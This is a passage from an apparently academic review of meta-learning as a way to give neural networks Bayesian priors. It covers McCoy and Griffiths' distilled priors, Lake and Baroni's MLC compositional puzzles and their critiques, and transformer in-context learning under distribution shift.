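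McCoy and Griffiths also varied the prior while keeping the rest of the method fixed. They trained some networks on practice languages without "plus" and others on practice languages without synchrony. On eight test languages that required repetition but not synchrony, the networks that had practised without "plus" did much worse than those that had practised without synchrony. On eight that required both, removing either primitive caused a similar loss. This is close to the stricter control that the original comparison lacked, because the networks had equal amounts of practice under different priors. The content of the practice languages affected what the networks could learn quickly.

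The method also applies outside language. In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) used it to give a network a prior for learning concepts.

### From formal languages to English

McCoy and Griffiths also trained the network on the collection of parents' speech to children that was too large for the program learner. It contains 8.6 million words according to the published article, slightly more than in their 2023 preprint. The practice languages had used only 10 symbols, while the English text had a vocabulary of 17,096, so the researchers replaced the network's input and output layers with randomly initialised ones and kept the meta-trained weights in between.

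They measured performance by perplexity, where a score of 20 means that the network is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The meta-trained network scored 19.66 and the standard one 19.75, a very small difference but consistent across 40 runs. A prior should have little effect here, because the training set was large and the test sentences came from the same distribution. With other amounts of text and network sizes, the meta-trained weights often helped substantially and never did substantial harm.

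McCoy and Griffiths looked for a larger effect on sentences that are rare in ordinary speech. They gave the networks pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "Who will the judge and the spy visit?" and "Who will the judge visit the spy and?" A network was correct if it assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. On four collections of such pairs, the meta-trained network was more accurate by under 0.5 to about 1.4 percentage points.

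They also tested two features of English that seemed related to the primitives. One was recursion, in which a sentence repeats the same kind of phrase, as in "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". The meta-trained network usually performed better than the standard one as the number of phrases grew. When the researchers removed the recursion tests from one of the four collections, the difference in accuracy disappeared: the meta-trained network scored 73.1 per cent and the standard one 73.3 per cent.

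The other feature was priming, the tendency to assign a higher probability to a sentence when a similar one has just occurred. Parents often repeat themselves, and 2.8 per cent of the sentences in the collection were identical to the one before. When a test sentence followed a copy of itself, perplexity fell more for the meta-trained network than for the standard one. McCoy and Griffiths had expected this, because the synchrony primitive produces repeated strings.

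McCoy and Griffiths repeated the English tests with networks meta-trained without one of the primitives, and the results only partly matched their explanation. Leaving out "plus" hurt performance on recursion, as they had expected, but so did leaving out synchrony. Priming was equally strong in all the meta-trained networks, so synchrony could not have caused it. They conclude that the method reliably transfers a prior to languages like those used in meta-training, but that its effects are less predictable elsewhere.

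*Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, a comment on the study, disputes that the simulations demonstrate rapid learning of English. The results give some support to that criticism, because the network with a transferred prior still learned from millions of words and achieved only slightly lower perplexity than a standard network trained on the same words.

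### A preference for simplicity, or the ability to count?

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, propose that the network may have succeeded on formal languages because it acquired useful mechanisms, such as counters, rather than the prior's preference for short descriptions. An LSTM that can already count a's and b's has little left to learn when it is trained on a language with equal runs of each, whereas one with random weights would first have to learn to count.

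They tested the two explanations by changing the practice languages. They generated 5,000 languages whose descriptions were 0 to 100 bits long. Some LSTMs practised mostly on languages with short descriptions and others mostly on languages with longer ones. If a network acquires the prior its practice languages come from, the second group should have learned simple languages less well. Both groups did about equally well, and much better than networks without meta-training.

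In another experiment, each LSTM was first trained on a single language, with the symbols changed at random between episodes. Initial training on one suitable language, such as the one made up of equal runs of a's, b's and c's, helped the LSTMs with other languages at least as much as initial training on all 5,000. By contrast, an exact Bayesian learner whose prior gave all its weight to one language could never learn a different one.

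The choice of language mattered, since practice on "any number of a's", which requires no counting, did not consistently help. Goodale and colleagues also tried gated recurrent units (GRUs), a similar kind of network that earlier work had found unable to count without limit. The same practice did not help the GRUs.

These results are strong evidence that the network did not copy the preference for short descriptions, but they have limitations. Since no description was longer than 100 bits, the "complex" prior favoured medium complexity. Goodale and colleagues used a version of MAML that needs less computation because it ignores how a change in the starting weights alters the effect of the inner update. They inferred the presence of counters from the networks' behaviour and did not look for them inside the networks. When a network practised on a single language, they trained each copy on short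 strings and tested it on longer ones. They do not describe doing this with the 5,000 languages, so this difference may explain part of the advantage of practising on a single language.

McCoy and Griffiths removed a primitive and found that networks struggled with languages that needed it. Goodale and colleagues changed how often simple languages appeared and found no effect. These results are compatible if practice teaches a network the operations that the languages require, but not the prior weight of each language. A network that has already learned to count would still have an inductive bias, since it would learn counting rules more easily than others, but it would not have the particular prior that the designer specified.

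McCoy and Griffiths also found that their method worked less well for transformers, the kind of network used in most large language models. They suggest that LSTMs are better at some of the mechanisms needed for these formal languages. That explanation fits the account based on mechanisms, since a prior would not by itself depend on what the network can easily compute. A related approach omits the Bayesian model and uses ordinary pretraining on formal language. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) reports that this can improve how well language models learn natural language.

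### Can starting weights be a prior?

McCoy and Griffiths chose MAML partly because of a theoretical argument that it estimates a prior. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018) set out this argument in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*. They imagine that each task j has its own ideal weights φⱼ, drawn from a prior p(φ | θ) that all the tasks share. The probability of the data from all the tasks is then

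p(X | θ) = ∏ⱼ ∫ p(Xⱼ | φⱼ) p(φⱼ | θ) dφⱼ

where Xⱼ is the data from task j. Choosing θ to make this probability as high as possible is known as empirical Bayes, because it estimates the prior from data. The integral is too hard to calculate for a neural network. Grant and colleagues replace it with a single setting of φⱼ, reached from θ by a few steps of gradient descent. The quantity to minimise then becomes the sum of the copies' test errors, which is what MAML minimises.

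In this account, the prior p(φ | θ) comes from stopping early, since a few steps of gradient descent can't take the weights far from where they started. Suppose a weight starts at 0, the value that best fits the task's data is 8, and each step halves the remaining distance. The weight reaches 4 after one step and 7 after three. A Bayesian learner with a normal prior centred on 0 would also choose 4 if the prior variance equalled the variance of the likelihood, and 7 if the prior variance were seven times as large. After k steps, the equivalent prior variance is 2ᵏ − 1 times that of the likelihood. After ten steps this factor is 1,023, so the prior has almost no influence.

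Grant and colleagues proved that the match is exact for linear regression with squared error and normally distributed noise. A neural network that predicts symbols meets neither condition. They argue that a few steps of gradient descent still act as an implicit prior in such a network, but do not derive its form. Their result does not establish whether the prior around the starting weights resembles a preference for short descriptions.

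Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* that the network did not receive a prior in the usual sense. A Bayesian learner weighs the prior probability of every hypothesis against its fit to the data. MAML only changes where learning starts, and the network then learns each new language by reducing its prediction error, with no term for the prior. If training continues long enough, nothing in that objective prevents the network from memorising its examples.

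Well and colleagues tested this by training one of McCoy and Griffiths's published networks for longer. The original procedure made 6 passes through a training set of 10 strings and 15 passes through a set of 100. When Well and colleagues made 55 passes, the error on the training strings kept falling while the error on a million test strings gradually rose. They report overfitting in all 56 languages, and two other training schedules gave similar results.

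The overfitting was easiest to see when the test contained many new strings. One language consists of strings that begin with "a" and end with "b". Its test set had 13,717 different strings, and only 6 of them were among the 10 training examples. In another language, the number of "a"s is always a power of two. Almost 96 per cent of its test set consisted of "a" and "aa", which were both in the training set, so a network could do well by memorising.

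This does not contradict Grant and colleagues' account, since their formula implies that the prior fades as training continues. McCoy and Griffiths had also optimised the starting weights for learning from at most 20 batches of newly sampled strings, not for 55 passes over the same few strings. Even so, further calculation should bring a Bayesian learner closer to its posterior, whereas this network depends on someone stopping its training at the right time.

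McCoy and Griffiths gave feedback on a draft of the comment but do not appear to have published a reply.

### Strings longer than those in training

The score on 25 common strings can't show whether the network learned a rule that also works for longer ones. For example, in the tests' version of the language with n a's followed by n b's, a string stops growing with probability 1/3 at each step, so only about 1 string in 25,000 has an n above 25.

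Well and colleagues tested the meta-trained network on every n from 1 to 1,000. They counted an answer as correct if the network predicted the end of the string at the right moment and not before. They ran the same test on strings of n a's, n b's and n c's. In every case, once the network failed at some length, it failed at all greater lengths.

| Training strings | Largest n in training, a's and b's | Largest n correct, a's and b's | Largest n in training, a's, b's and c's | Largest n correct, a's, b's and c's |
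|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 51 | 8 | 21 |
| 100 | 9 | 39 | 11 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 38 | 20 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 42 | 27 | 66 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 45 | 30 | 82 |

After 10 training strings, the network handled runs of a's and b's almost 13 times as long as any in those strings, so it could not have just memorised them. Fewer than one in a hundred million strings from this language is long enough to make the network fail, so ordinary testing would almost never reveal the error.

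But unlike Yang and Piantadosi's learner, the network did not learn the exact rule. Its limit on a's and b's stayed between 38 and 51, even when the training set grew 10,000-fold. On longer strings, it predicted the end too early, by a margin that grew with n, as a counter that gradually loses count would. An LSTM can in principle count exactly, so the architecture does not explain the failure. Nor does the designer's prior, because equal runs of a's and b's have a very short description in McCoy and Griffiths's notation.

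The network also did worse than the exact rule on common strings. After 100,000 training strings of a's and b's, its average loss per symbol was still about 8 per cent higher. Well and colleagues weighted each string by its probability, so very long strings contributed almost nothing to this difference.

Goodale and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested LSTMs on strings up to length 40 from the language each had been trained on. The networks handled longer strings when the language required only counting, but did worse when it required storing the order of earlier symbols, as in nested brackets or copied strings.

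Well and colleagues did not include an LSTM with random starting weights in their length test. Goodale and colleagues compared meta-trained LSTMs with untrained starting weights across different languages, but their main scores covered strings only up to length 10. The meta-trained network's advantage in learning from few examples is therefore well supported, but neither study measured whether it also outperforms a standard network on much longer strings. A simple test would be to train both networks on the same ten strings and record the length at which each first makes a counting error.

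## Training a network on many small language puzzles

Test data can also differ from training data by combining known words in new ways. Someone who learns the verb "to dax" can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice", but a standard network may need many examples of the new verb in use. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni measured this failure of compositional generalisation, then trained a network to overcome it using 100,000 small puzzles in invented languages. The network matched people on the original test, but in later tests small changes to the puzzles could make it fail.

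### The SCAN commands

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, created SCAN, a set of commands that the learner translates into actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes two left turns, a jump and three walks. SCAN's 13 words form 20,910 commands, each with one correct translation. Lake and Baroni tried 180 recurrent network designs. For each test, the table gives the accuracy of the best design for that test and of the design they judged best overall.

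| Test commands | Best design for this test | Best design overall |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| "Turn left" in combinations, after training on it alone | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| "Jump" in combinations, after training on it alone | 1.2% | 0.08% |

After training on a random 4 per cent of the commands, the networks were about 93 per cent accurate on the rest. In the "jump" test, they trained on "walk twice", "run twice" and many similar commands, but on "jump" only by itself. They then failed on almost every command that combined "jump" with other words. "Turn left" was much easier because left turns also occur in the translations of other commands, such as "walk left".

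The training data are equally consistent with a language in which "twice" repeats every action and one in which it repeats every action except jumping. The choice between them therefore depends on the learner's inductive bias. People would presumably choose the first, but the networks had no such preference. Their internal representations of "run" and "look" were similar (0.73 on a scale where 1 means identical in direction), but those of "jump" and "run" were nearly unrelated (0.15).

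Lake and Baroni acknowledged that a network might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added some combined "jump" commands to the training data. The networks learned the pattern gradually, with accuracy on the remaining combined commands rising to 38.3 per cent when 8 were added and 88.4 per cent when 32 were added. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

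### A puzzle in an invented language

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) introduced a training method called meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). The network practises on many puzzles, called episodes. In each one, it sees examples of an invented language and has to translate new phrases into rows of coloured discs. The table shows 8 of the 14 examples in a puzzle that Lake and Baroni used for testing.

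| Phrase | Discs |
|---|---|
| dax | yellow |
| fep | red |
| blicket | pink |
| gazzer | green |
| dax wif | yellow, yellow, yellow |
| fep zup dax | red, yellow, red |
| dax kiki blicket | pink, yellow |
| fep zup dax kiki blicket | pink, red, yellow, red |

The first four words each stand for a colour. "Wif" repeats the disc before it three times, "zup" puts the second disc between two copies of the first, and "kiki" swaps whatever stands on either side of it. The last example shows that "zup" applies before "kiki".

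In the examples, "gazzer" appears only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN. One of the test phrases is "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif". The part before "kiki" gives green, red, green, and the part after it gives three yellows. "Kiki" swaps the order of the two parts, so the answer is yellow, yellow, yellow, green, red, green. This answer has six discs, while no example in the puzzle has more than four.

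The network is a small transformer with about 1.4 million weights. It receives the test phrase and all 14 examples as one string, separated by markers, and produces the discs one at a time. Its weights stay fixed after training, so unlike a network trained with MAML, it has to learn each new language from the examples in its input.

The words change their meanings between puzzles. In another puzzle, "fep" swaps the phrases around it, "kiki" is a blue disc and "blicket" repeats everything before it. The network can't rely on memorised meanings, so it has to work them out from the examples each time. A program randomly generates each language, with four colour words and three rule words. Every rule arranges copies of one or two phrases in some order. The program acts as a prior because it determines which rules the network practises and how often.

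### Comparing the network with people

Lake and Baroni reserved the grammar of the puzzle above for testing and gave the same task to 25 people. The participants learned the rules in stages, with feedback, and could look at the examples while answering the ten test questions. An answer counted as correct only if every disc was right.

| Learner | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People | 80.7% |
| MLC, best of ten runs, most probable answer | 100% |
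| MLC, average of ten runs, most probable answer | 92.9% |
| MLC, best of ten runs, answers sampled from its probabilities | 82.4% |
| Same kind of transformer, trained only on the 14 examples | 0% |

The last network was not trained on the practice puzzles, so its failure could reflect narrow training. Lake and Baroni therefore also trained it on all of them, but without the examples that gave the words their meanings in each puzzle, and its accuracy did not improve. Another network received the examples but was trained only to copy answers already among them. It predicted people's answers far worse than MLC did, scoring −1,586 against −358 on the logarithmic scale used for the number game, where higher is better. Training on many languages was evidently not enough, and the network also had to be trained to apply their rules to new phrases.

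Lake and Baroni also tested GPT-4, the strongest language model available to them in 2023. It answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly when the examples were ordered from shortest to longest, but only 14 per cent when they were in random order. Much stronger language models have appeared since.

MLC's sampled accuracy was close to people's partly because Lake and Baroni trained it to make human-like errors. They gave the network the correct answer for 80 per cent of the practice questions. For the other 20 per cent, they generated answers that imitated people's habits of matching each word to one disc and mixing up the order of a rule's arguments. The network learned both habits, but matching each word to one disc accounted for 56.3 per cent of its errors, more than twice the human share.

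A symbolic model that knew the true grammar and made the same kinds of error predicted people's answers about as well as MLC, scoring −357. In a second task, 29 people guessed the meanings of seven phrases without seeing any examples. After training on some participants' guesses, MLC predicted the others' guesses better than a symbolic model with three built-in human biases, scoring −693 compared with −1,009.

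One of those biases is to assume that different words have different meanings. If "dax" means red, people usually assume that "zup" means something else. In a further experiment, people relaxed this assumption when other examples contradicted it or when more colours were available. Overall, they followed it in 68.2 per cent of their answers, while a network trained on both earlier tasks followed it in 98.0 per cent. A network trained on people's answers from this experiment followed it in 68.6 per cent, but this shows only that the network could fit those answers. Lake and Baroni conclude that MLC needs training for the kinds of generalisation it will have to make.

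A meta-trained network can show some human learning patterns without being trained to imitate people directly. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a network that learned to combine rules about colours and animals. Like people, it did better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

### What the practice covers

Lake and Baroni also used MLC on SCAN. They repeatedly shuffled the meanings of "jump", "walk", "run", "look", "left" and "right", each time giving the network ten examples from which to infer the current meanings. The network got 0.22 per cent of combined "jump" commands wrong, compared with 99.27 per cent for the same kind of transformer without this practice.

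The shuffling makes the test less unfamiliar. A training command such as "walk twice" can appear in a practice puzzle as "jump twice", so the network has seen "jump" in combinations before the test begins. The shuffling also teaches the network that these verbs behave alike, which people already know. Lake and Baroni supplied this knowledge when they chose which words to shuffle, in effect adding a human-like prior through the training data.

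The shuffling did not help with longer action sequences in SCAN, where the error rate was 100 per cent. The network also failed completely on three kinds of unfamiliar sentence structure in COGS, a test of translating English sentences into logical formulas. In the disc puzzles, it could produce rows longer than those in the examples, but its practice puzzles had included rows of up to eight discs.

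Lake and Baroni say that meta-learning succeeds when the new puzzle resembles the practice puzzles, even if its test question differs from the examples supplied with it. They do not expect meta-learning to enable a standard network to handle puzzles outside the practice distribution.

The network can still learn rules that it has never practised. Lake and Baroni found 26 rules that had not occurred in any of the 100,000 practice puzzles, and the best networks applied them correctly over 99 per cent of the time. All 26 produced rows of eight discs, a length that had occurred in practice.

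### New phrases in the same language

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) examined a version of the network that had been trained only on correct answers, so its mistakes can't come from imitating human errors. They kept the original test grammar and its 14 examples, but replaced the test questions with 100 randomly generated phrases. They tried each phrase with every assignment of words and colours. The network always solved 51 of the phrases, sometimes solved 24, and never solved 25.

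One of the phrases it only sometimes solved differed from an original test question by one word. In the vocabulary of the puzzle above, the original was "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif" and the new phrase was "dax zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif". The answer to the original is six green discs, so a network could put the parts in the wrong order and still be right. The answer to the new phrase is green, green, green, yellow, green, yellow, which a network would get wrong if it made that mistake.

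Goodale and Mascarenhas tested this pattern 4,320 times with the examples in their original order. At Lake's suggestion, they also tested it with the examples shuffled, in case the original order was unusually difficult.

| Answer | Original order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,993 | 2,785 |
| Wrong, but possible if the words are grouped differently | 1,045 | 934 |
| Wrong however the words are grouped | 1,282 | 601 |

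Shuffling the examples raised accuracy from 46 to 64 per cent. Accuracy also depended on which colour appeared only by itself in the examples. With the original order, it was 62 per cent for green and 16 per cent for yellow. Neither the order of the examples nor the choice of colours gives any information about the rules, so a learner that applied Bayes' rule to these puzzles would ignore both. The network therefore updated inaccurately even on a language made entirely of familiar kinds of words and rules.

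Some of the 25 phrases the network never solved may have more than one reasonable interpretation. Lake and Baroni's grammar resolves such cases by applying its rules in a fixed order, but the network's input does not include that order. Ambiguity does not explain the errors in the table, because the example "fep zup dax kiki blicket" shows the correct grouping.

Nobody has tested people on the new phrases. Goodale and Mascarenhas suspect that people would not make the network's errors, and argue that anyone who claims the network has human-like ability should check. The original participants answered about a fifth of their questions incorrectly, so people would probably get some of the new phrases wrong too, but it is unknown whether they would miss the same ones as the network.

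*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) found similar inconsistencies on 200 other puzzles that Lake and Baroni had set aside to monitor training. On the three hardest puzzles, the network answered only 41, 52 and 54 per cent of the questions correctly. In the worst case, it confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice", although the examples distinguished them. These were extreme cases, and a typical run averaged 95.3 per cent across the 200 puzzles. But 179 of the puzzles used the same set of rules as a puzzle in training, apart from the names of words and colours, so the high average is weak evidence that the network can handle new sets of rules.

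### Repeating something once, four times or nine times

Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the rule from "repeat three times" to "repeat n times" and adjusted the examples to match. The network could learn the rule when n was between 2 and 8, although its accuracy fell as n increased. It failed when n was 9 and when n was 1. The rule leaves the disc unchanged when n is 1, so the length of the answer alone does not explain the failures. When n was outside the range from 2 to 8, the network could not even copy an answer that was already in its input.

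The practice puzzles explain this range, because every rule in them produced between two and eight discs, and longer results were rarer. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained new networks on different mixtures of rules. A network that never practised rules of length four could not reliably repeat something four times, although it had practised shorter and longer rules. A network that practised all lengths from two to eight equally often did even worse and struggled to generalise at all.

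An exact Bayesian learner that used the practice distribution as its prior would also fail at one and nine repetitions, because it would give those rules zero weight. It would fail at four too if the practice puzzles left out that length. These errors therefore come from the content of the prior. The sensitivity to colours and the order of examples comes from poor updating. People would presumably fill the gap at four, because they would expect a language that can repeat things three or five times to allow four.

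In Goddard and colleagues' experiments with linear rules, wider training allowed networks to handle rules they had not practised. Broad practice does not always have this effect, since MLC failed at four repetitions even though that rule lies between familiar ones.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for an explanation

Lake and Baroni presented MLC as an answer to a 1988 challenge from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, so anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann".

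A symbolic system has this property by default. It might represent the first sentence as I(a, b, c), where I stands for "introduced" and a, b and c stand for Ann, Bill and Claire. The same parts can also form I(b, c, a), so a system that can build the first sentence can normally build the second. A neural network need not represent the three people as separate parts, so it may handle one sentence but not the other.

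*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) describes the argument as a dilemma. Either neural networks fail to reproduce systematic behaviour, or they reproduce it by implementing a symbolic system. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement such a system, but they thought the network would then describe the mind's hardware, while the symbolic system would still explain the mind's thinking.

So one network's systematic behaviour is not enough to refute them. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate this with a language that has only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A machine could store them as a list and use all four perfectly. But the list would not explain why every speaker knows all four and nobody knows only three. To explain that, we would have to say that the sentences are built from the parts a, b and R. Goodale and Mascarenhas object that Lake and Baroni report what their network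 does without showing why the training should guarantee systematic behaviour. This objection would remain even if the network had solved all 100 new phrases.

Woydt and colleagues set a somewhat different standard. They argue that a training method would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn's main criticism of networks if it reliably produced compositional ability, but that a single successful network would not. By that standard, the inconsistent answers count directly against MLC.

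Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, defend neural networks in another way, in work that predates the 2026 tests. They point out that networks now produce many of the behaviours that researchers once took as evidence for symbols in the mind, so those behaviours no longer show that people think by manipulating symbols. In their view, symbolic systems describe the problems that minds solve, while neural networks may give a better account of how minds solve them.

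They also argue that people are not perfectly systematic, so a network trained on symbolic tasks may describe human thinking more precisely than a purely symbolic model. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that people can make mistakes for many incidental reasons even when they have the underlying ability. The failures they found also occurred in the version of MLC trained only on correct answers, which Lake and Baroni had presented as following rules more strictly.

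Griffiths and colleagues concede that a gap in compositional ability remains between networks and people, and that small changes to the input can still alter a network's behaviour unexpectedly. They also note that networks acquire these abilities from data generated by symbolic systems, as MLC did from practice puzzles that came from explicit grammars. They recommend studying a network's internal workings as well as its answers to find out whether such training makes it implement a symbolic system or do something different.

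## In-context learning when the task lies outside the training prior

Lake and Baroni's network uses in-context learning on its language puzzles, and researchers have also studied this ability on simpler problems, such as fitting a line to points. The exact Bayesian answer to such a problem is often a short formula, so researchers can measure how far a network's answer is from it when a task is unlike those in training.

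### Why practice on many tasks produces Bayesian predictions

Suppose a program generates practice tasks. For each one it draws a rule h from a distribution P(h), then some examples D that follow the rule, then a new input x with its answer y. The network sees D and x, and gives each possible answer a probability q(y). Training lowers the network's average log loss. Over all the practice tasks with the same D and x, this average is

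−Σ p(y | x, D) log q(y) = −Σ p(y | x, D) log p(y | x, D) + Σ p(y | x, D) log [p(y | x, D) / q(y)]

where each sum runs over the possible answers. The first term on the right does not depend on the network. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when q(y) equals p(y | x, D). The best possible network therefore outputs

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, h) P(h | D)

with the sum running over the rules. This is the Bayesian average over rules, and its prior is the distribution of practice tasks. If training penalises squared error instead of log loss, the best output is the mean of the same distribution.

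Suppose that half the coins in a collection land heads 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time. After one head, Bayes' rule gives the first kind a probability of 0.9, so the chance of another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A network can learn to output 0.82 without calculating a posterior, because 82 per cent of the training sequences that begin with a head continue with another, and predicting that frequency minimises the log loss.

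The argument covers only sets of examples that can occur in training. Training does not determine the network's output for any other set. An exact Bayesian learner's prediction is still determined by its prior, as long as the prior gives that set nonzero probability.

### An exact learner whose prior is far off

Suppose each answer is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise with variance σ², and the prior for each weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². The posterior mean of the weights is then

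ŵ = (XᵀX + (σ²/τ²) I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X holds the inputs with one example per row, y holds the answers, and I is the identity matrix. Statisticians know this formula as ridge regression. With a single input it becomes

ŵ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + σ²/τ²)

The term σ²/τ² pulls the estimate towards zero, and its influence fades as examples accumulate.

Suppose the prior and noise variances are both 1, every input is 1 or −1, and the true weight is 10, ten standard deviations from the prior mean. After n examples, the estimate averages 10n/(n + 1), and the posterior standard deviation is 1/√(n + 1).

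| Examples | Average estimate | Posterior standard deviation | Distance from the truth, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 99 | 9.9 | 0.10 | 1 |

The exact learner recovers from a very bad prior, but only because a normal prior gives every possible weight some probability. Until it recovers, it is overconfident, because its uncertainty estimate depends on the number of examples and not on how surprising they are.

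### Learning a family of rules from a list

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer on linear rules with 20 inputs. Least squares, the standard way of fitting a line without a prior, recovers such a rule exactly from 20 noiseless examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. It reached a similar error when it was trained on only 10,000 different rules. Choosing the best of those 10,000 would have given an error of about 0.5, so the transformer was not simply looking up memorised rules.

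*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested how many rules a network has to practise before it can learn new ones. If the prior covers only the practised rules, the exact Bayesian answer is a weighted average of them. Transformers trained on up to about 64 rules closely matched this answer and could not learn new rules. With many more rules, they departed from it and learned new ones. For small transformers, the change came at about 2,900 rules. The new rules came from the same distribution as the practised ones, so the networks had in effect moved from a prior over the practised rules to a prior over the distribution they were drawn from.

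Goddard and colleagues, by contrast, tested networks on rules from outside the training distribution. Each rule was a direction in a ten-dimensional space, and training covered only directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. The networks began to handle all the rules when that angle reached about 120 degrees, or about 135 degrees when the examples were noisy.

In ten dimensions, a range of 120 degrees contains about 94 per cent of all directions, so the region left out of training was small. But the threshold stayed at about 120 degrees in three dimensions, where that range contains only 75 per cent, and it did not change with the number of layers in the network. Networks trained on a narrow range made smaller errors than least squares within that range when they had few examples. Goddard and colleagues also cite a study in which transformers failed on test rules at right angles to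 all the training rules, so training on a wide range of rules does not help with every unfamiliar one.

### Unfamiliar noise

The comparison with Bayes' rule is more revealing when the network must also estimate how noisy the examples are. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, trained transformers to predict both an answer ŷ and a standard deviation σ̂. The loss on each prediction was

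log σ̂ + (y − ŷ)² / 2σ̂²

which penalises a small σ̂ when the error is large and a large σ̂ when the error is small. The noise variance in practice came from a bell-like distribution on positive numbers, with a mean of about 1. One transformer practised on 4,096 tasks and another on 65,536. On new tasks from the same distribution, both came close to the exact Bayesian prediction.

The researchers then changed the typical standard deviation of the noise to about 0.5, 2 or 4. If the linear rule is already known, the exact Bayesian estimate of the variance after n examples is

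(20 + ½ × sum of squared errors) / (19 + ½n)

When the true standard deviation is 4, this gives an estimate of about 2.0 after 10 examples, 3.4 after 100 and 3.9 after 1,000. The estimate is certain to converge on the true value, but slowly, because the prior carries as much weight as 40 examples.

The exact learner in the experiment, which also had to infer the linear rule, converged towards the right noise level in all three tests. The transformers' estimates differed from the exact learner's, most when the shift was large or the pool of practice tasks was small. Liu and colleagues conclude that a network can match the Bayesian prediction on familiar tasks without performing Bayesian inference. The network may, for instance, have stored properties of the practice distribution in its weights instead of estimating them from the examples.

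### Shifted inputs and longer prompts

The ridge formula uses the inputs it receives but not the distribution they came from, so an exact Bayesian learner with this model needs no adjustment under covariate shift. Trained transformers lack this protection. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by drawing a separate variance between 0 and 2 for each of the eight inputs in every training task, instead of setting all the variances to 1. The network then performed better on four unfamiliar input distributions, including one with a variance of 4 for every input and one with correlated inputs.

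The ridge formula is also unaffected by a change in the number of examples, but a transformer's predictions can get worse. Liu and colleagues trained networks on at most 44 examples per task and tested them on up to 100. A network with positional encoding, which marks the place of each example in the input, got much worse beyond 44. Without positional encoding, predictions stayed close to the exact ones. But a network trained on 45 to 100 examples did worse with fewer than 20, even without positional encoding.

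### Rules of a different kind

When a rule lies outside the family of rules a transformer was trained on, the transformer tends to fit the closest rule from that family. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one transformer on linear rules, another on quadratic rules and a third on rules computed by small ReLU networks. They gave each transformer examples from the other two families. With enough examples, each did about as well as a model from its own training family fitted to the same examples by gradient descent.

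An exact Bayesian learner with the same prior would do no better on tasks outside that prior, as with the straight-line model that Wilson and Izmailov describe. The failure therefore comes from what the prior contains.

On four unfamiliar kinds of rule, a transformer trained on all three families did about as well as the best transformer trained on only one. Wang and colleagues proved a related result for a Bayesian mixture of linear tasks. The mixture shifts weight towards training tasks that fit the examples better and whose inputs resemble the new ones. A broader prior therefore helps by offering a closer approximation to the true rule, even if it does not contain that rule.

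Language models can classify sentences using meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", which is often cited as evidence that they learn new tasks. Wang and colleagues also examined this evidence. They found that a small transformer could use unfamiliar labels after training on enough different ones, but only when a familiar kind of rule assigned the labels. When they replaced the familiar linear rule with a quadratic one, training on more labels did not help.

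### A sudden collapse, and what Bayes' rule predicts

Some researchers attribute failures under distribution shift to the transformer itself. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on polynomials whose inputs and coefficients lay between −1 and 1, then tested them on polynomials with a wider range of coefficients. The examples had no noise and determined each polynomial completely, so least squares always recovered it.

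The table gives average squared errors for straight lines. Kernel ridge regression makes the same predictions as a Gaussian process, in this case one whose prior favours smooth curves. The exact Bayesian column was calculated, not measured in the experiment. The calculation assumes many evenly spread examples and a learner that allows for slight noise but assigns zero probability to coefficients outside the practice range. This learner settles on the nearest permitted coefficients, and if the test coefficients run from −c to c, its average error is 4(c − 1)³/(9c).

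| Test coefficients | Transformer | Exact Bayesian limited to −1 to 1 | Kernel ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 0 | 0.002 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.008 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 1.19 | 0.022 |
| −5 to 5 | 4.29 | 5.69 | 0.057 |
| −10 to 10 | 27.06 | 32.40 | 0.230 |

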